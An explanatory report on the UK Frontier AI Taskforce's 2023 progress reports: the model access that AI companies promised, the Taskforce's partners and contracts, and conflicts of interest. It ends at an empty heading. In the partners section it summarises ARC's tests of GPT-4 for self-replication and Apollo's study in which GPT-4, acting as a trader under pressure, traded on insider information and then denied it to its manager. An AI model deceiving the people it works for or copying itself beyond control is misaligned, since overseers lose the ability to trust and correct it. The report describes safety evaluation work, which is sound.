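# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce's 2023 progress reports and its access to AI companies' models

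## What was the Frontier AI Taskforce, and what did its two reports cover?

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a team in the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) from April to November 2023. Its job came to be assessing the risks of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Its chair, the technology entrepreneur and investor Ian Hogarth, wrote two short progress reports, dated 7 September and 30 October 2023, before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On 2 November, the summit's second day, the government turned the Taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI).

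### Origins and money

The Frontier AI Taskforce began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers first announced in March 2023 and gave £100 million in initial funding on 24 April. A foundation model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text, images or other data so that it can serve for many tasks. The taskforce's emphasis was different at first, and the UK government's funding announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, covered economic growth and "sovereign" national capability as well as safety. Ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public service procurement, and expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They modelled the taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce and had it report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary.

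Safety research became the priority when Ian Hogarth was appointed to lead the Taskforce. Ministers announced his appointment on 18 June in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the State of AI report, an annual survey of the field, since 2018. Ministers also said in the release, in a single sentence, that AI companies had committed to give the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. Although the Taskforce was described as a start-up inside government, the ordinary rules applied to it. DSIT's most senior civil servant, the Permanent Secretary, was accountable for its spending, and the department's ministers answered to Parliament.

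The Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Twelve days later, ministers told Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI (*UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, UK Parliament, 2023). They also kept public sector uses and national AI capability in its remit. Hogarth mentions no public service pilot in either progress report, so by the autumn almost all the work the Taskforce described publicly was on safety.

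On 12 September, Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, gave evidence alongside Hogarth to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry, *Large language models* (2023). He said the £100 million was spread over five years and compared it with a national research budget of about £7 billion a year. He was "a little nervous about all this attention on quite a small investment", and a little annoyed to hear that government lacked expertise, because he had advised it for seven years.

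### Evaluations and kinds of access

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. In late 2023 that mostly meant the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, the examples given in the government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*.

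DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties. It is not a pass/fail test, and DSIT said its evaluators would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the first year of testing under AISI. Some tests are sets of questions with automatic grading. In others, the model gets software tools and a task, such as finding a "flag" that the testers have hidden in a target computer. Specialists also probe models by hand (red-teaming), and some studies compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. Automated tests take a few days, while the full expert work can take several weeks. Failure to find a dangerous ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because a better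 prompt or better tools might have revealed it.

Pre-deployment testing is evaluation of a model before its developer releases it, when the findings can still affect the release. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published three days before Hogarth's second report, singled out this stage for outside evaluation because some release decisions are irreversible. For example, once a developer has put a model online for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

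What testers can learn also depends on what the developer lets them do. The most limited access is to the public version that any customer uses. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and that usage limits can prevent a tester from running enough trials for a statistically sound result. Any harm the tester discovers may also already be happening.

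A version without safeguards removes the first handicap. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. A "helpful-only" version has not been trained to refuse, and a developer may also let the tester switch off the filters. The tester then sees roughly what a user could get by bypassing the safeguards.

Access to an unreleased model gives testers time to examine it before launch. This is separate from whether safeguards are on, since a company can share an unreleased model with every safeguard on, or a released one with them off. However, Charnock and colleagues note that the developer may keep changing the model, so that customers receive a different version from the one tested.

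A tester with permission to fine-tune a model can train it further on data they choose. This can bring out abilities that no prompt reveals, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. The UK government held that evaluators could not fully judge the risks of a widely distributed model without fine-tuning it. Anyone who has a copy of such a model can also train it further.

The deepest form of access lets testers see a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a particular input. Testers can then look for internal representations of things like lying, or change the internal values and observe the effect. This sometimes exposes dangerous behaviour that questioning the model misses entirely. Companies have the most reason to refuse this access because it could help someone copy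 the model, but testers can work on the company's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on its servers.

Testers who can only send inputs and read outputs have "black-box" access, whether the model is public or unreleased and whether its safeguards are on or off. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluations are still black-box. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still found no common framework for describing the access evaluators receive. The word "access" on its own in a 2023 government document therefore leaves out most of what a tester would want to know.

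### The two reports

Hogarth wrote the reports like a founder's updates to investors, keeping them short and upbeat and including job advertisements. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) issued the first after eleven weeks of work under him. Its central argument was that a neutral third party had to develop the tests for frontier models, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". The rest was mostly about staffing. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, would become Research Director while keeping his university post. David Krueger of Cambridge would help to plan the research before the summit. Hogarth had brought in Ollie Ilott from the Prime Minister's private office to run the civil service side. The report also included a first list of partner organisations.

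The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its second report seven weeks later, announcing more partners and two prominent recruits. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of advanced AI. Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, would work on evaluating AI's effects on society. Hogarth forecast that in the first half of 2024 a handful of companies would finish training models that could bring another significant jump in capability. For the summit's opening day, his team had prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The AI Safety Institute later recorded that these demonstrations opened the summit.

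The second report also covered computing power, which academic and public researchers had far less of than companies did. The Taskforce had supported DSIT and the University of Bristol in setting up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of specialised AI chips. The University of Bristol's *Unprecedented £225m investment to create UK's most powerful supercomputer in Bristol* (2023) gave a budget of £225 million and an opening date of summer 2024, but a later announcement by the university put completion in summer 2025. The budget was separate from the Taskforce's and more than twice as large. Isambard-AI was still only a plan in October 2023, so the Taskforce could not use it for tests that year.

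### Three years, fifty years, a hundred and fifty

Hogarth chose the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI as the measure by which the public could judge his progress. When he arrived in June, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience. The first report put the team's total at over 50 years and the second at 150, which Hogarth described as tripling the team's capacity.

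The figures show that a department with almost no expertise of this kind acquired some quickly, although companies paid far more. Hogarth told the Lords that his recruits could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector. The measure is otherwise hard to interpret. It adds people's careers together, so one professor with twenty years' experience counts for as much as four researchers with five years each. Hogarth never defined "frontier AI" experience. Rajkumar had paused a PhD to join, so his three years presumably include doctoral study. It is also unclear how part-time members such as Gal were counted.

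When the Communications and Digital Committee pressed him on 12 September, Hogarth said that the team had 10 people "with real frontier expertise". If those are the people behind the 50 years of experience, they averaged about five years each. He gave no headcount in the second report. By February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) counted two dozen researchers with over 165 years of experience between them, or about seven years each, so the total had grown little since October. The first report had mentioned scaling up the team by "another order of magnitude" but gave no date. Total years of experience don't show which models the researchers could access or what they had tested.

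### The advisory board and its critics

The first report named seven members of an advisory board. Three held national security posts: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had led an OpenAI team working on making language models behave as intended. The others were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP and senior figure in the medical profession, and the vice-chair, Matt Clifford, who was helping to prepare the summit for the Prime Minister.

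At the Lords hearing, Baroness Harding of Winscombe objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She also worried that Hogarth was building a team from a single discipline. Another witness had cited the Warnock report on fertility treatment as an example of careful regulation, and Harding reminded Hogarth that Mary Warnock was a philosopher, not a biologist. Hogarth asked for patience, promised more board members and pointed to Stokes-Lampard as someone from outside security and AI. When Harding asked whether the Taskforce was about risks rather than opportunities, he called it "a sequencing challenge". He said national security risks came first because the consequences of neglecting them could be so severe, and that capacity in other areas would grow in parallel. He cited the WannaCry cyberattack, which had disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts, to show that security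 failures affect ordinary people.

That is a fair defence of the order of work but a weaker one of the board, since one ethicist among the advisers would hardly have delayed the work on cyberattacks. Chowdhury's recruitment and the demonstration on societal harm partly addressed Harding's point, but Hogarth announced no new board members in the second report. In October, the campaign group The Citizens made a harsher criticism. In *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), it warned of undue influence by private interests and of members who belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The group used members' backgrounds to infer what the Taskforce might decide. Those backgrounds are grounds for scrutiny but not evidence of a biased decision.

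Hogarth's own investments were the more concrete problem. He told the peers that he had reviewed them all with Sarah Munby, DSIT's Permanent Secretary, and was selling those that conflicted with the role. He said there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and giving up valuable shares for it. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, wanted the arrangements made public. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the measures, but that it was commercially sensitive and would stay private.

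DSIT later published the details in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. Four of his holdings fell within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold the first three, along with a stake in Faculty, an AI company that became one of the Taskforce's partners. The sales used prices from June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from anything that happened afterwards. He kept the Stability AI shares under an arrangement that denied him any personal gain from them. These terms are strict, but when the two progress reports appeared, the public had only a general assurance to rely on, even though Hogarth had held shares in one of the companies whose models his team planned to test.

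### From Taskforce to institute

The government launched AISI on 2 November 2023 with the Taskforce's research team as its core. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the advisory board also stayed. DSIT promised to fund the institute at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level every year to the end of the decade, as long as it could show that it still needed the money. AISI took over the safety research and evaluations. DSIT took back the work of finding public sector uses for AI and building national capability, which had been the main reasons for the £100 million in April.

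## What access had the companies promised, and what did the reports claim?

In June 2023, three AI companies promised the British government "early or priority" access to their models. Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the promise, so its contents are known only from ministers' and officials' descriptions, which changed over the next five months. Hogarth called the access "deep" in September. In late October the Prime Minister spoke as if Britain already had it, but four days later Hogarth wrote that his team was still working to secure it. The most useful evidence on who was right comes from the Prime Minister's summit representative, who told MPs on 8 November that officials were getting the models in the form the public would have, while the formal agreements were still being negotiated.

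### From "early or priority" to "deep"

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023, and they issued a joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Sunak himself announced the access pledge separately on 12 June, in a single sentence of his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023). He said the three companies had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The purpose was to build better evaluations and to understand the opportunities and risks of the systems.

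That wording left the companies a lot of discretion. "Early" access suggests a model that the developer has not yet released. "Priority" access could mean only that the recipient goes ahead of other customers for a product already on sale, and because Sunak joined the two with "or", a company could keep its promise by giving priority access alone. He also didn't say who would receive the access. The trade publication Tech Monitor took him to mean British researchers, including those in universities, in an article republished as New Statesman's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* (2023). Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government* named the government itself as the recipient. Ministers settled this six days later, when they announced Hogarth's appointment and said the Taskforce would receive the access.

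It remained unclear what the companies would hand over. Tech Monitor asked all three how the access would work, and only Anthropic replied, according to New Statesman. Anthropic said that it supported Sunak's work on research and safety and looked forward to "collaborating with this effort and others like it", which did not answer the question. Engadget, which also asked the three for comment, warned that the pledge did not necessarily mean complete access to the models or their code. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) described the details as still unclear. It also raised the worry that companies could influence how government approached the safety of their own products, since no law yet set the terms. The worry is a reasonable one for model access, because a company that decides what evaluators may do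 with a model also limits what they can find.

In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report, on 7 September, Hogarth wrote that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI "have already committed to giving us deep model access". He attributed this to the Prime Minister's announcement, but Sunak had not used the word "deep" or anything like it. Hogarth explained that the access was meant to keep his researchers from being "constrained in their ability to work on model evaluations", which is a much larger promise than priority access. Either the companies had privately offered more since June, or Hogarth was describing the access he wanted.

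Press reports three weeks later make the second explanation more likely. On 29 September the Financial Times reported that British officials were negotiating with the companies to examine the internal operations of their language models. Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies' Technology* (2023), which summarised the story, says the developers were reluctant because they might reveal proprietary information or become targets for cyberattacks, and that nothing obliged them to agree. Information Age's summary, *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*, says the parties had never settled the extent or technical details of the June access. Neowin's summary, *UK government wants firms to explain the inner workings of their AIs*, notes that the model weights were among the things the government wanted to inspect.

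An Anthropic spokesperson said that sharing weights would have "significant security implications". The company was looking instead at providing its model through an API, which lets outside users send inputs to a model running on the company's own servers. An unnamed person close to the talks said the companies were not being obstructive, but "there is no button these companies can just press to make it happen" (both remarks are quoted in Information Age). All three summaries rest on one newspaper story with mostly anonymous sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. Anthropic's comment, however, came from the company itself, three weeks after Hogarth had written that Anthropic was committed to deep access. In it, the company explained why it would rather not share weights, the deepest kind of access.

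### What Hogarth's aims would have required

Alongside the pledge, Hogarth mentioned evaluations, fine-tuning and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal values to try to work out how it produces its answers. These three kinds of technical work need quite different things from a developer.

For evaluations, "deep" access could mean testing an unreleased model with its safeguards off, which a company could allow without revealing the weights.

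Fine-tuning requires more access, though a developer can still offer it through an interface. Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September that to assess the risk a frontier model poses to cybersecurity, "you ultimately need to have that expertise in fine-tuning these models" and in extending what they can do (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Interpretability research requires the most access, because it depends on the model's weights and activations.

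In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report, Hogarth linked only evaluations to the companies' pledge. He mentioned fine-tuning and interpretability in the next sentence, which was about his team's work with No10 Data Science, the data team in Downing Street, to get the necessary computing power. The distinction matters because a tester needs large computing resources of its own mainly for models whose weights it holds. A customer who fine-tunes a model through a company's interface uses the company's computers.

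In autumn 2023 the Taskforce could have got such weights without asking Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, because Meta had released Llama 2 for others to download and adapt. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, who sat beside Hogarth at the hearing, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that his company had fine-tuned Llama 2 "within a matter of days". So Hogarth's plans for fine-tuning and interpretability were feasible even if the three companies had agreed to neither.

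Hogarth did, however, write that a core goal was to give government researchers "the same resources" for safety work that they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. Researchers at those companies can study the internals of their employer's models, so if he meant the phrase literally, he wanted access to weights. The September reporting suggests that officials did ask for that access, but there is no sign that any of the three companies agreed.

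### "Already trusted", and still "to secure"

Sunak returned to the subject on 26 October, in a speech at the Royal Society announcing the AI Safety Institute. He said the AI companies "have already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models" (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023), that no other country had this access, and that it was one reason Britain was well placed to set up the institute. Earlier in the speech, though, he had said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. If both statements were accurate, the government had privileged access but had not yet used it for safety testing.

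The Frontier AI Taskforce's second report came out four days later. In it, Hogarth described the June pledge as one of "early and deeper access", and wrote that his team had since been working with the companies "to secure this world first model access". The June pledge had used "or" instead of "and", so the new wording committed the companies to more than early access alone. "Deep" had also become "deeper", with no indication of what it was deeper than. The report referred to "several large AI companies" instead of the three named earlier, so readers can't tell from it whether one had withdrawn or others had joined.

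Hogarth began that report with a list of what the Taskforce had achieved in seven weeks, covering recruits, partners, the Bristol supercomputer and the research programme for the summit. He did not list model access, and the government did not mention it in its summary on the Taskforce's web page for the report. An agreement with the world's leading AI companies would have been Hogarth's best news, so its absence from the list is a fairly good reason to think he did not have one.

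On 2 November, Sunak again described access as something the UK already had. In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". Quartz listed OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI among the companies. Inflection had not been part of the June announcement, so the UK had no publicly known prior access to its models.

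The government's founding paper for AISI, dated the same day, was more cautious. DSIT repeated the Prime Minister's announcement that leading companies "had pledged" to give the Taskforce "priority access", then added, "We will seek that these companies will also provide access for the Institute". (The version now online dates from January 2024.) AISI was the same team, with the same chair, in the same department, so a signed contract with DSIT would presumably have carried over. The sentence reads as though DSIT was relying on the companies' goodwill towards the Taskforce and hoped it would extend to AISI.

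| Date (2023) | Speaker | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Sunak | "early or priority access" | Promised |
| 7 September | Hogarth, for the Frontier AI Taskforce | "already committed to giving us deep model access" | Promised |
| 26 October | Sunak | "already trusted the UK with privileged access" | Held |
| 30 October | Hogarth, for the Frontier AI Taskforce | working "to secure this world first model access" | Being secured |
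| 2 November | Sunak | "deepen the privileged access that the UK has" | Held, with more promised |
| 2 November | DSIT | companies "had pledged"; government "will seek" | Promised to the Taskforce, sought for AISI |

Hogarth included almost none of the details a reader would need to judge the access in either report. He named no model that his team had used or would use, and gave no date by which any company would provide one. He did not specify whether the access meant an ordinary account, a version without safeguards, an unreleased model or the weights. He set out no terms, such as who could see the results, whether the Taskforce could publish them, or whether a company could end the arrangement. DSIT came closest to addressing publication in the founding paper, where it hoped that AISI would be able to "share the results, as appropriate", but this was part of what the government meant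 to ask for.

### What the companies published

Before the summit, the UK government asked several leading AI companies to set out their safety policies across nine areas. It published an official page about these policies on 27 October. The companies had an obvious opportunity in their replies to describe what they had promised in June.

Google DeepMind (2023) mentioned access in one clause, listing "structured model access for selected researchers" among the priority areas in which it was collaborating with the Taskforce. Structured access generally means that outsiders use a model through an interface the developer controls, without receiving a copy, so the phrase fits Anthropic's remark in September about an API. In its introduction, DeepMind did not identify the researchers or the model, and "collaborating on" access could describe a working arrangement or a plan for one. DeepMind also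 reserved the word "frontier" for the next generation of models, which it was still "anticipating", so nobody outside the company could yet have tested a DeepMind frontier model in that sense.

On 26 October, the day of Sunak's speech at the Royal Society, OpenAI (2023) published an update for the summit. It reported progress on voluntary commitments the company had made in July and described its work on a Preparedness Framework, a plan for handling the risks of its most capable models.

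Google DeepMind wrote that it and other AI labs had made the July commitments "publicly with the US government", but for the British pledge, outsiders had only the Prime Minister's sentence and paraphrases of it. Without a text of the pledge from 2023, it is impossible to say whether Hogarth's "deep" overstated it or Sunak's "early or priority" understated it. The later *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* commits the company in writing to give AISI "priority technical access".

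### What officials told MPs

Sunak and Hogarth might both have been right if the government had some access and was negotiating for more. Matt Clifford's evidence to MPs six days after the summit supports that reading (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Clifford had been the Prime Minister's representative for the summit and was vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board.

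Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked whether the developers at the summit had agreed to provide full access to their models. Clifford reminded her that three leading companies had agreed in the summer to give the Taskforce access. He said the government was not asking them for the weights "at this stage". To test for risks, he said, it needed access "in the form that the public will have", and officials already had that. The formal agreements were still "being negotiated for those three", and he called them "hugely complex" because of the commercial, security and intellectual property questions involved.

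Clifford had sounded more definite earlier in the session. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative, asked whether a model could learn from the government's tests and so pass dangerous knowledge to other users. Clifford replied that "the agreements that we have" with the companies included "logging-free access", under which the government's inputs would not go into any future version of the model. This benefits testers whose questions draw on secret knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks. But "agreements that we have" is hard to reconcile with agreements "being negotiated". Interim terms may already have been in force while lawyers worked on the full contracts, or Clifford may have been describing a clause in a draft.

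By either account, the government had some access by early November, so Sunak's "privileged access" had some basis, though it overstated what Clifford described. Hogarth's "to secure" was closer to the legal position, since the contracts with all three companies were unfinished.

Sunak's and Hogarth's accounts may also differ because Sunak was counting a promise of access as access. That could explain "trusted the UK with" on 26 October, but it fits badly with "the privileged access that the UK has" a week later. Alternatively, Hogarth's paragraph may have been out of date when he published it. The Frontier AI Taskforce's second report shows signs of having been drafted at different times. In one place Hogarth refers to the Royal Society speech as "last week", and in another he puts the summit "just a week's time" away, though it was two days away when he published the report. But if the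 companies had signed in the last days of October, Clifford would have had no reason to tell MPs on 8 November that negotiations were continuing.

Clifford's phrase "in the form that the public will have" does not make clear which models he meant. It could include an unreleased model that officials used through a chat window, but he did not claim that they had one. He described pre-release testing as something companies had just agreed to do with the models they would launch in 2024. The more modest interpretation is that in November 2023 the government was using released models on somewhat better terms than an ordinary customer.

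Clifford also told MPs that, as a principle, a government should have enough access to test a model in whatever form the public will get it. If the public will use a chatbot, the government should test the chatbot. If customers can fine-tune the model, testers should be able to as well, and if the developer will release the whole model, testers need all of it. This principle ties the depth of testing to what an ordinary user could do, and it gives companies little excuse for refusing. It accounts less well for people who bypass the safeguards or steal the weights, because they don't use the model in the form the company intended. He conceded that anticipating what a bad actor might do was probably the hardest part of the problem.

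By that standard the government already had a claim to fine-tuning access, at least from OpenAI, which had announced two days earlier that it was making fine-tuning easier for customers. Clifford did not tell the committee whether officials had this access, but he did say that the testing he had described did not require full weights. That may well be right for evaluations, but without full weights from the companies, the Taskforce had no obvious way to do the interpretability research Hogarth had planned in September, except on models that anyone could download.

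## Which outside organisations did the reports name, and what were they to do?

Hogarth named eleven outside organisations that would work with the Taskforce. Most were small non-profits or specialist companies, and their tasks included testing whether AI models could help hackers and building software for shared research. He did not write that any of them would share the access to models that AI companies had promised the government. At least one of the demonstrations they helped prepare for the Bletchley summit used GPT-4, which anyone could already pay to use.

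A count of eleven partners is slightly generous because it includes Redwood Research and RAND. In its first report, the Frontier AI Taskforce announced four partnerships and added that it would "also be engaging with" those two organisations. AISI's *First Progress Report*, a short web summary, also gives the number as four. The government announced three more in mid-October, in a release that Dean (2023) reposted as *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks*. When the Taskforce added the last two on 30 October, it listed Redwood and RAND as partners too. Hogarth didn't explain what, if anything, had changed for them.

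| Partner | Announced (2023) | Task |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | 7 September | Risks "just beyond the frontier" |
| Redwood Research | 7 September ("engaging") | Help with the same agenda |
| RAND | 7 September ("engaging") | Help with the same agenda |
| Center for AI Safety | 7 September | Links with other scientists |
| Trail of Bits | 7 September | AI and cybersecurity |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 7 September | Evaluations of social effects |
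| Advai | October | Weaknesses in frontier systems |
| Faculty | October | Help that models give to novice attackers |
| Gryphon Scientific | October | Language models in the life sciences |
| Apollo Research | 30 October | Loss of human control |
| OpenMined | 30 October | Infrastructure for shared research |

### Loss of control

ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Californian non-profit, had the most relevant experience. It was to study risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit, which presumably meant abilities that the models of 2023 lacked but their successors might have. Redwood, another Californian safety non-profit, and a team at RAND, the American policy research institute, would help, but Hogarth gave neither a task of its own.

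ARC's team had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release for an ability it called autonomous replication and adaptation. A model with this ability could get money and computing power, copy itself to new machines and cope with obstacles without human help. OpenAI described the work on GPT-4 in the system card, a safety document published with the model in March 2023. The testers connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate tasks to copies of itself. They then investigated whether this program could make money and set up more copies, given a cloud server, a small budget and an account with a language model service. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at this.

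ARC had only limited access to GPT-4 before its release. Its testers could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which OpenAI said was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. ARC arranged the testing directly with OpenAI, months before Sunak announced the June pledge. The arrangement shows that OpenAI was willing to let outsiders test an unreleased model, but not what access the British government had.

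Apollo Research was much newer, having launched in London that May. It studied how language models behave and work internally, and was particularly interested in deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Apollo was already working with Hogarth's team on loss of human control when he announced the partnership.

Dan Hendrycks and his team at the Center for AI Safety were to "interface with and enable the broader scientific community" before the summit, which sounds more like liaison than testing. The centre was best known for a one-sentence statement in May 2023, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

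### Cybersecurity, biology and safeguards

Trail of Bits, an American security consultancy, would study risks involving both cybersecurity and frontier AI. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in checking safety-critical software, was to lead the work. At OpenAI she had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes code. Hogarth wrote in September that the two teams were "kicking off a deep collaboration", but Trail of Bits had already finished one contract by then. The government's register of public contracts lists it as running from 24 July to 21 August, for "structured foundation evaluations around cyber capabilities" (Contracts Finder, 2023).

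A second contract followed in September. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Framework Award Form* gives its title as "Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security". This suggests officials wanted to assess how hacking ability might spread around the world, as well as to test individual models. The published form omits the specification, so it is unclear which models the firm was to test.

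Advai, a British company, looked for the points where AI systems fail. It had "grown out of UK Ministry of Defence contracts", according to *DSIT (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology) and the Frontier AI Taskforce* (Carruthers, 2023). Its job for the Taskforce was to research the vulnerabilities of frontier systems. The government linked the October contracts partly to "risks around current safeguards".

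Faculty, which sold AI software and consulting, had to find out how far a language model could "uplift a novice bad actor's capability", and how future systems might increase the risk. Uplift is how much more someone can do with the model than without it, for example with only a search engine. Testers can measure this on a public model, though the model's safeguards may make the uplift look smaller than it could be. Faculty had worked for the government for nearly a decade, and had helped to build the NHS's early warning system for COVID-19 and a Home Office tool for detecting Islamic State propaganda online.

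Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy, advised governments on public health and defence against biological threats. According to the notice on Contracts Finder, its assignment was to find out how far language models could accelerate research in the life sciences. This question concerns risks as well as benefits, because a model that speeds up legitimate biology could also speed up work on a weapon. The Taskforce counted biosecurity among its partners' areas of expertise.

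### Social effects and shared infrastructure

The Collective Intelligence Project was a non-profit that designed new ways of governing powerful technology. Its co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, were to join the Taskforce on secondment and develop "social evaluations" for frontier models, a term Hogarth didn't define. That October the project published an experiment with Anthropic in which about a thousand Americans helped write the principles for a chatbot, and the Taskforce listed the work among recent publications by its team and partners.

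OpenMined's task was the most closely related to access. The non-profit built open-source software for managing access to data, computing power and models. Such tools can let researchers analyse data or models that stay on their owner's computers, which could ease companies' worries about sharing weights. OpenMined was to "develop and deploy technical infrastructure" for safety research across governments and research organisations. It joined two days before the summit, so any system the Taskforce wanted for sharing access had yet to be built.

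### Partners, access and the summit demonstrations

Hogarth described the companies' pledge as giving access to "researchers in the Taskforce". Siddarth and Huang might have qualified while on secondment. It is less clear that a contractor working from its own offices would have. Hogarth mentioned no arrangement for contractors, and the published contract notices contain nothing about model access. Partners could still use public models like any other customer, or rely on their own agreements with developers, as ARC Evals had.

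The Taskforce prepared the 1 November demonstrations with its partners, so they offer a partial check. The government had said that findings from the Advai, Faculty and Gryphon contracts would feed into the summit's presentations and discussions. Hogarth listed the demonstrations' four themes in his second report but did not name the models used.

The model used in at least one demonstration is publicly known. Members of the Taskforce presented a study in which Apollo had made GPT-4 the trader at an imaginary investment firm. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo described it later that month in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. In the simulation, the firm was doing badly, the manager wanted better results, and the model had failed to find safe trades. A colleague then told it about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had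 been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it often bought the shares anyway and gave the manager a different reason. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it often denied it.

Nobody had told or trained GPT-4 to deceive. But Apollo had designed the situation to put the model under pressure, so the study shows that such deception can happen but not how common it would be in ordinary use.

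GPT-4 had been on sale since March, so Apollo needed no privileged access to run the experiment. The one demonstration that can be checked is therefore no evidence that the June pledge had produced anything. The Taskforce may still have had privileged access, since a familiar product may have been the best choice for an audience of ministers, and the other demonstrations may have used something else.

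### How the government chose and paid them

In his first report, Hogarth invited any organisation that could "step up" to get in touch, but the contracts on record went mostly to suppliers that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had picked without a competition. The largest was Faculty's, at £487,325 for work between 5 September and 3 November, according to Contracts Finder. DSIT wrote in its *AI Safety Research Services* notice that only Faculty could do the work "owing to technical reasons", and referred to "a unique capability" that it did not identify.

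DSIT gave much the same reason for paying Advai £122,870 and for awarding Trail of Bits a second contract, worth £406,100. The Advai notice on Contracts Finder describes research "regarding a unique capability Advai have". The Trail of Bits notice is on Find a Tender, the register for larger contracts. The notices don't describe the capabilities, so an outsider can't test whether each of the three suppliers had a unique one. The summit was only weeks away, so the lack of time for a competition probably mattered too.

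Gryphon's direct award was much smaller, at £52,776 according to Contracts Finder. Trail of Bits had also earned £164,700 for its summer contract, and Consolidate's *Trail of Bits, Inc* page, which collects government contract data, lists another £88,000 for the first month of the autumn phase. Excluding that £88,000, the four companies' contracts total about £1.2 million, a little over 1 per cent of the Taskforce's £100 million.

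DSIT concluded its contract with Faculty two days before the first report, but Hogarth left the company out of his list of partners, and in October the government wrongly presented the deal as one made since that report. Hogarth had owned a stake in Faculty, which he sold because of his role. The notices don't show whether he had any part in choosing the company, and its long record of government work gave officials other reasons to pick it. Even so, DSIT should have given a fuller explanation than "technical reasons" for a direct award to a company in which the Taskforce's chair had held shares.

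The institute that replaced the Taskforce made new direct awards to three of the four suppliers. In January 2024 Faculty received a three-month contract worth £1,054,475. Its subjects included "jailbreaking" (getting round a model's safeguards) and spear-phishing (fraudulent messages aimed at a particular person), according to Contracts Finder (2024). Gryphon's new contract was worth £392,487, and Trail of Bits received £255,600 to evaluate AI "guardrails".

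The registers appear to hold no 2023 notices for ARC Evals, Apollo or Redwood. These organisations may have worked unpaid or received grants, which the government doesn't publish in the same way. "Partner" therefore covered paid contractors, people on secondment and groups whose terms are unknown.

### Christiano's two roles

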